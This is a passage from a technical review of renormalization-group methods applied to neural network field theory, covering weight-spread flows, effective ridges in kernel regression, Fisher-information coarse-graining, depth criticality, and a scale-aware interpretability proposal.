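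Gauss-net's propagator gives a further reason to doubt that four dimensions mark a boundary for this network. The boundary matters when p² exceeds m² over a wide range of frequencies, so that the propagator falls as 1/p², but Gauss-net has no such range. Its kernel varies over a distance ξ = √(d_in/2)/σ_W, and the strength of a wave of frequency p is proportional to exp(−p²ξ²). On a grid with spacing ξ/2, the highest-frequency waves have less than 10⁻¹⁷ of the strength of the lowest-frequency ones, so refining the grid further adds almost nothing.

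At frequencies well below 1/ξ, where the approximation applies, m² dominates. The relative size of non-Gaussian effects is then about ū₄/ū₂², which shrinks in proportion to k^(d_in) as k decreases. Averages over large regions therefore become Gaussian in any number of dimensions, including one, and they do so faster in higher dimensions. Erbin and colleagues likewise expect interactions to have weak effects in this range.

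A high input dimension also does not make the output at a single point more Gaussian. At x = 0 the input weights have no effect, so Gauss-net's connected four-point function there is 161/N for every d_in when σ_W = σ_b = 1.

Erbin and colleagues solved the passive flow equations numerically from one starting point, ū₂ = 1, ū₄ = −0.5 and ū₆ = 0.01, but did not compare the flow with real networks. They found that solutions extend over a wide range of scales only if the quartic coupling starts negative and the sextic one positive. They also derived more elaborate equations for frequencies around 1/ξ and above, where the local approximation fails, but did not test those either. A test would have to average the outputs of sampled networks over larger and larger cells and measure the couplings of the averages.

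### The active flow: a different weight spread

The active flow keeps the data fixed and changes the networks. Gauss-net's kernel suppresses frequencies above k = √(2/d_in) σ_W, so the standard deviation of the weights looks like an ultraviolet cutoff. Erbin and colleagues require the propagator to keep the shape exp(−p²/k²)/k² for every k and put this into the Wetterich–Morris equation. They ignore how the four-point part depends on the frequencies inside the integral. The result is

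σ_W du₄/dσ_W = (4 − d_in) u₄

If it holds, measuring u₄ for one value of σ_W is enough to find it for all the others.

They tested this on Gauss-net with one-dimensional inputs and σ_b = 1, at ten widths from 2 to 1000. They varied σ_W from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.5, then used 20. For each setting they sampled 30 batches of 30,000 networks and calculated u₄, which is 24 times λ, at the same six inputs within 0.01 of zero that Halverson and colleagues had used. u₄ was negative, and its magnitude fell as a power of σ_W. The theory gives an exponent of magnitude 3. *Renormalization in the neural network-quantum field theory correspondence*, a workshop paper by Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022), reports fitted magnitudes of 2.99 at width 2 and 3.08 at width 1000. Slides by Erbin (2022), *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, add 3.09 at width 100.

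In the equation, u₄ grows as σ_W³ for d_in = 1, whereas the simulated coupling falls as σ_W⁻³. Both results are correct because they measure the field in different units. The simulations use the network's actual output, while the derivation rescales the output until the propagator has the form exp(−p²/k²)/k². For any d_in, this rescaling changes the exponent from d_in − 4 to 4 − d_in, so whether the coupling grows or shrinks with σ_W depends on the choice of units.

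A short calculation explains why the law holds at every width. The input weights and output weights are both proportional to σ_W. Multiplying all the input weights by σ_W has the same effect as multiplying the input by σ_W, and this is also true of Gauss-net's normalizing factor. With σ_b fixed and the output bias left out,

f_W(x; σ_W) = σ_W h(σ_W x) in distribution

where h is a random network of the same width with σ_W = 1. The connected four-point function thus gains a factor σ_W⁴. The four kernels in the integral that divides it gain σ_W⁸, and changing the integration variable from y to σ_W y takes away σ_W^(d_in). Dividing gives

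u₄(x; σ_W) = σ_W^(d_in−4) u₄(σ_W x; 1)

The inputs on the right-hand side are σ_W times larger, but in the simulations they are still at most 0.2, and u₄ has hardly changed at inputs of that size.

This argument does not require a wide network, weak interactions or a field theory. Erbin and colleagues were puzzled that the scaling worked even for very narrow networks, where an expansion in small couplings should fail, and they presented their derivation as the solution. The rescaling explains it more simply. They describe the active flow as "entirely fixed by dimensional analysis".

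The claim that one measurement fixes the coupling at every σ_W is therefore true, but the networks it covers are rescaled copies of those already measured. If we leave out the output bias, the non-Gaussian part of the four-point function for inputs near zero is the same fraction of the Gaussian part at every σ_W. Wilson's method averages over fine detail and then rescales what is left, and the active flow includes only the rescaling.

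Erbin and colleagues ask how general the law is. The rescaling holds for any activation function in a network with one hidden layer, but the exponent can change. For ReLU-net without biases, the output is proportional to σ_W², so u₄ varies as σ_W⁻⁸ at a fixed cutoff in every input dimension. The law also does not predict what happens if σ_b, the activation function or the number of layers changes. Deeper networks with curved activation functions would provide a real test, because σ_W also affects the signals between their hidden layers, and rescaling the input cannot undo this. Erbin and colleagues list deeper networks, more input dimensions, ReLU-net and training as future work.

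### Networks built with an ultraviolet cutoff

*Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons* (2025) later studied the ultraviolet cutoff in a network design that reproduces a particular field theory exactly at infinite width. In a finite network, some of the 1/N corrections depend on the cutoff in ways that no adjustment of the original theory's mass and couplings can absorb, so the error is not simply about 1/N times the correct answer. The paper leaves open whether a different architecture could avoid the problem.

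*Constructive Neural Network Field Theory* (Frank, 2026) carries out Wilson's averaging on the parameters of a network. The target is φ⁴ theory in a finite two-dimensional region, where ultraviolet divergences are milder than in three or four dimensions. Each band of frequencies has its own group of neurons, and each band extends to twice the frequency of the one before. The neurons' frequencies and phases are random, and their coefficients start out Gaussian. Once the frequencies and phases are fixed, averaging over one band is an ordinary integral over finitely many coefficients.

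Frank proves that the contributions of the bands have a finite sum, so the cutoff can go to infinity for suitable choices of the widths. Taking the cutoff and the width to infinity in either order gives the same φ⁴ theory. This flow removes actual degrees of freedom, one band at a time, but it depends on neurons that Frank sorted by frequency in advance. The hidden layer of an ordinary network has no such ordering.

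## Flows that coarse-grain data modes, parameters or layers

A flow for an ordinary network needs another rule for what to discard first. Halverson and colleagues used the size of the inputs, and Erbin and colleagues used the spacing of a grid or the spread of the weights, all for untrained networks. Later authors rank the parts of a network by how much can be learned about them from the training data, or follow the signal from layer to layer.

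### Modes that the data cannot teach

Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, applied Wilson's averaging to Gaussian process regression. This method predicts a function from noisy observations, assuming that the function came from a Gaussian process with a known kernel K. It also describes infinitely wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Given P training inputs X with observed values y, the average prediction at a new input x* is

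f̄(x*) = K(x*, X) [K(X, X) + r𝟙]⁻¹ y

Here K(X, X) is the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and 𝟙 is the identity. The ridge parameter r is the variance of the noise. A larger r makes the prediction follow the data less closely.

The kernel can be split into modes, which play the part that frequencies play in Wilson's method:

K(x, x′) = Σ v_k φ_k(x) φ_k(x′)

The functions φ_k are uncorrelated over the data and have an average square of one. A random function from the process is a sum of them, with independent Gaussian coefficients of variance v_k. When the ridge r and the number of data points P are both large, regression recovers a fraction v_k/(v_k + r/P) of the target's k-th mode. If v_k is far below r/P, regression recovers almost none of that mode.

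Unlearnable modes still disturb the learning of the others, because every observation includes their contribution. In the simplest case, the values of φ_k at different data points behave like independent random numbers with mean zero. The unlearnable modes add Σ v_k φ_k(x_i) φ_k(x_j) to the entry of K(X, X) for data points i and j. On the diagonal, where i = j, every term is positive and the sum averages c, the total variance of these modes. Off the diagonal the terms have random signs and largely cancel. The unlearnable part of the table is therefore roughly c𝟙, which has the same form as the noise. We can drop these modes from the kernel if we also change the ridge:

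r → r + c

For example, with 100 data points and a ridge of 0.1, the threshold r/P is 0.001, so 10,000 weak modes with v = 0.0001 each are unlearnable. Their total variance is 1, and removing them raises the ridge to 1.1. The recovered fraction of a stronger mode with v = 0.01 is then 48%, compared with 91% if calculated from the original ridge.

Jefferson and colleagues derive the shift by averaging over all possible data sets, which makes the modes interact even though the network is infinitely wide. They remove the weakest modes first, in thin slices that each add their variance to the ridge, and stop at the first learnable mode, which depends on the amount of data. Earlier theories of kernel regression already contained a similar effective ridge, so the new parts are mainly the derivation and the definite stopping point.

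The flow also predicts how error falls with more data. Suppose that v_k falls as k^−(1+α), the target has the same spectrum, and the observations contain no noise. The modes beyond the k-th then have a total variance of about k^−α/α, which acts as an effective ridge. Setting v_k equal to this ridge divided by P gives k ≈ αP, so the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to the data and the error falls as P^−α. With a fixed ridge, the exponent would be α/(1+α). For α = 1, ten times more data cuts the error by a factor of 10 with the effective ridge and about 3 with a fixed one. The exponent α agrees with an earlier calculation by another method, but the approximation is at the edge of its range because the effective ridge is about as large as the error.

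The modes of real data are not independent Gaussian variables. A discarded mode may be large at the same inputs as a retained mode, and it then adds more noise at those inputs. The ridge therefore depends on the input, and regression gives less weight to data where the noise is larger.

To test this, Jefferson and colleagues used Gaussian-distributed inputs and a kernel with only two modes, x and x² − 1. The target was x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both. Theories that treat the modes as Gaussian predict an average output of zero. Removing the quadratic mode instead multiplies the weight of each data point by 1 − (v₂/r)(x² − 1)², and the weighted target has a small negative correlation with x. The predicted slope is

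−120 (v₂/r) × v₁/(v₁ + r/P)

Regressions on simulated data sets of 100 points showed this effect, but it is tiny. With r = 400 and v₂ = 0.1, the slope is at most 0.03 in magnitude, while the target's typical value is 11. The shift is also less than 1% of the variation in slope between data sets, so it appears only in an average over many of them. The test supports the formula for regression but did not involve training a network.

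### Parameters that the data cannot pin down

Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*, coarse-grain the parameters of a trained network. They rank each parameter θ by its Fisher information,

I(θ) = E[(∂ log p/∂θ)²]

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the data. A small change δ in the parameter changes the model's predictions by ½I(θ)δ², measured as relative entropy. Parameters with high Fisher information are "stiff", because even a small change is noticeable. "Sloppy" parameters can vary widely without much effect.

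The Bayesian renormalization group sets a cutoff Λ and discards the information gained in training about every parameter with I(θ) < Λ. Howard and colleagues do this by redrawing these parameters from the distribution used before training. As Λ rises, more of the network returns to its untrained state, so the flow roughly reverses training. The method doesn't require a definition of distance between inputs, so it suits networks whose interactions link distant points.

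The ranking depends on how one writes the parameters. If the output depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, both parameters can have high Fisher information even though the data do not constrain θ₁ − θ₂. Ranking combinations of parameters would solve this, but it takes a lot of computation for a large network.

Their worked example is an infinitely wide cosine network with the kernel of a free particle of mass m. They keep the hidden layer at its random starting values and treat the trained output weights as independent of it. Resetting some output weights then only multiplies the kernel by a constant:

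K(p) = C s(Λ)/(p² + m²)

Here p is the frequency, C is a constant, and s(Λ) combines the variances and squared averages of the output weights. Changing s changes only the size of the field, much as in the active flow. The same factor divides both p² and m², so the distance over which outputs are correlated stays the same. The hidden neurons keep their frequencies, so no frequency disappears from the kernel. Howard and colleagues instead interpret the change in s as a change of mass, or as a lower cutoff on frequency.

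The example also leaves out what the network learned. Its average output is zero at every cutoff, whatever the target, because a cosine with a random phase averages to zero. In a real trained network, the output weights depend on the hidden neurons they multiply.

In their numerical experiment, Howard and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks, with hidden layers of 10, 10 and about 2000 neurons, on 200 examples of a quadratic function of two variables. They calculated the Fisher information of each network's parameters and redrew the parameters whose Fisher information was below a cutoff. As the cutoff increased, the average error hardly changed until a critical value and then rose steeply, as did the spread of outputs across the ensemble.

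Part of this result follows from the definition of a sloppy parameter, since small changes to one hardly affect the output. The experiment shows that large changes to many sloppy parameters at once are also fairly harmless. Redrawing the same number of parameters, chosen at random, would show how much of this is due to the ranking. The experiment gives no flow for the quartic coupling because the analysis treats the outputs as Gaussian throughout.

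### Depth as a flow

Each layer of a deep network turns one set of random functions into another, so we can also follow the kernel from layer to layer. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, which halves the average square of a signal that is symmetric about zero. Without biases, the kernel at a single input therefore obeys

K_(ℓ+1) = (σ_W²/2) K_ℓ

where ℓ counts layers. With σ_W² = 1.8, the kernel shrinks to 0.5% of its original size after 50 layers. With σ_W² = 2.2 it grows 117-fold. The gradients that guide training shrink or grow in the same way, which makes very deep networks hard to train. At σ_W² = 2 the signal keeps its size, and the network is critical. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the critical value is σ_W² = 1 with no biases. The kernel still shrinks there, but only as 1/(2ℓ) instead of exponentially.

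These formulas hold at infinite width. In a critical ReLU network with N neurons per layer, each hidden layer multiplies the kernel by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N. The factors are independent, so the average squared kernel grows by a factor of 1 + 5/N per layer. With h hidden layers, the four-point function at a single input exceeds its Gaussian value by

(1 + 5/N)^h − 1

| Hidden layers | Excess at N = 100 | Excess at N = 1000 |
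|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 63% | 5% |
| 50 | 1047% | 28% |

When h is much smaller than N, the excess is about 5h/N, so it grows with the ratio of depth to width, as Hanin found. Changing σ_W² doesn't affect the relative excess, because it rescales every network in the ensemble equally. Criticality keeps the typical signal steady, but individual networks still drift further from the average with each layer.

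Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, asked what conditions criticality places on the higher connected functions. These are infinite in number, but an engineer can adjust only the variances of the weights and biases. Their analysis uses the fact that once the values in one layer are fixed, the next layer's values are exactly Gaussian. A disturbance can therefore pass from one layer to the next only through the kernel.

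Let χ be the factor by which a small change in the kernel grows from one layer to the next. The connected four-point function involves two pairs of outputs, so a change in it grows by χ² per layer. A change in the 2k-point function grows by χ^k per layer, so none of these changes grows when χ = 1. For ReLU at a single input, χ = σ_W²/2. With σ_W² = 2.2, changes in the two-, four- and six-point functions grow over 50 layers by factors of about 117, 14,000 and 1.6 million.

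For several inputs, χ becomes a function of four inputs, and criticality requires each layer to pass on every small change to the kernel unaltered. Banta and colleagues show that the usual tuning of the kernel achieves this for two broad classes of activation functions, one that includes ReLU and one that includes tanh. The result holds for untrained networks at leading order in 1/N. It is consistent with the growth in the table because χ governs only how a layer transmits contributions from earlier layers. Each layer also adds a new non-Gaussian contribution of order 1/N, and at criticality these contributions accumulate at a steady rate.

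Banta and colleagues treat depth as a renormalization group flow. They average over the neurons in all layers but one to get an effective action for that layer, which has a quartic coupling of order 1/N. They then track how the action changes with depth. Their equation for the four-point function agrees with earlier calculations.

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner saw only a "spiritual resemblance" between renormalization and the passage from one network layer to the next. Wilson's steps preserve the predictions for a single field, whereas successive layers are different random functions, often with the same number of neurons, and their correlation functions generally differ. The distribution of a later layer does average over earlier ones, but the later layer need not be a coarser description of them.

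### Fixed points in the space of functions

In *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (August 2026) tried to describe width, depth and training in one framework. They treat the infinite-width Gaussian process as a fixed point, a theory that the flow leaves unchanged, and finite-width effects as perturbations around it. They propose that a network ensemble is close to critical when some of these perturbations grow or persist under the flow.

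Their calculations cover only part of the proposal. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they compare the kernel of a single network, computed from its own hidden neurons, with the infinite-width kernel. The relative error falls as N^−½. They also recover the 1/N fall of the output's fourth cumulant, or connected four-point function. Both results reflect the same random kernel errors, since errors of order N^−½ produce a fourth cumulant of order 1/N.

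Deep ReLU networks have a critical value of σ_W = √2. A disturbance decays over a depth of −1/log χ layers, which is about 9 layers at σ_W² = 1.8 and becomes infinite at the critical value.

None of these results determines which finite-width effects are relevant. That would require a beta function, and the one in the paper, β(g) = yg − ag² for a coupling g, is a schematic example whose y and a were not calculated from a network. Widening a network weakens its interactions, but it is not coarse-graining, because it compares different ensembles instead of averaging over part of one. Eric Howard and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how to coarse-grain. They list kernel modes as one option, which Jefferson and colleagues had already worked out for regression. Howard and colleagues discuss training as a change in the action but do not test a trained network.

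### Separating features by scale

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into "features" that people can often recognise. The features depend on the autoencoder's size. For example, a single feature for scientists in a small autoencoder may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others in a larger one.

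*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating this splitting as a change of scale. A renormalization scheme would take a trained network's features, a cutoff and a behaviour of interest, and return a smaller set of features ranked by their effect on that behaviour, along with a bound on how much the discarded features could change it. Such a bound could help to rule out dangerous behaviour hidden in details that an auditor had ignored.

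They plan to build a general tool for real networks and a toy model that shows how features combine across scales. They concede that nobody yet knows which scale is natural for a network, and that experiments will largely have to determine it. Criticality may not occur in real networks, the tool may need too much compute for the largest models, and guarantees proved in simple cases may weaken in realistic ones. A feature may shrink under coarse-graining and still have a large effect on behaviour. They expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" with physics.

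The existing flows mostly rank components by their average effect, and a worst-case guarantee is harder to get. In the two-mode regression, for instance, the discarded mode adds noise proportional to (x² − 1)². This factor averages 2 over the data, and a single ridge parameter captures only that average, but it reaches 225 at x = 4, a rare but possible input.

The proposal's main text does not analyse a trained model. The Bayesian scheme of Howard and colleagues comes closest, but it ranked individual parameters instead of features, in small networks that had learned a quadratic function.
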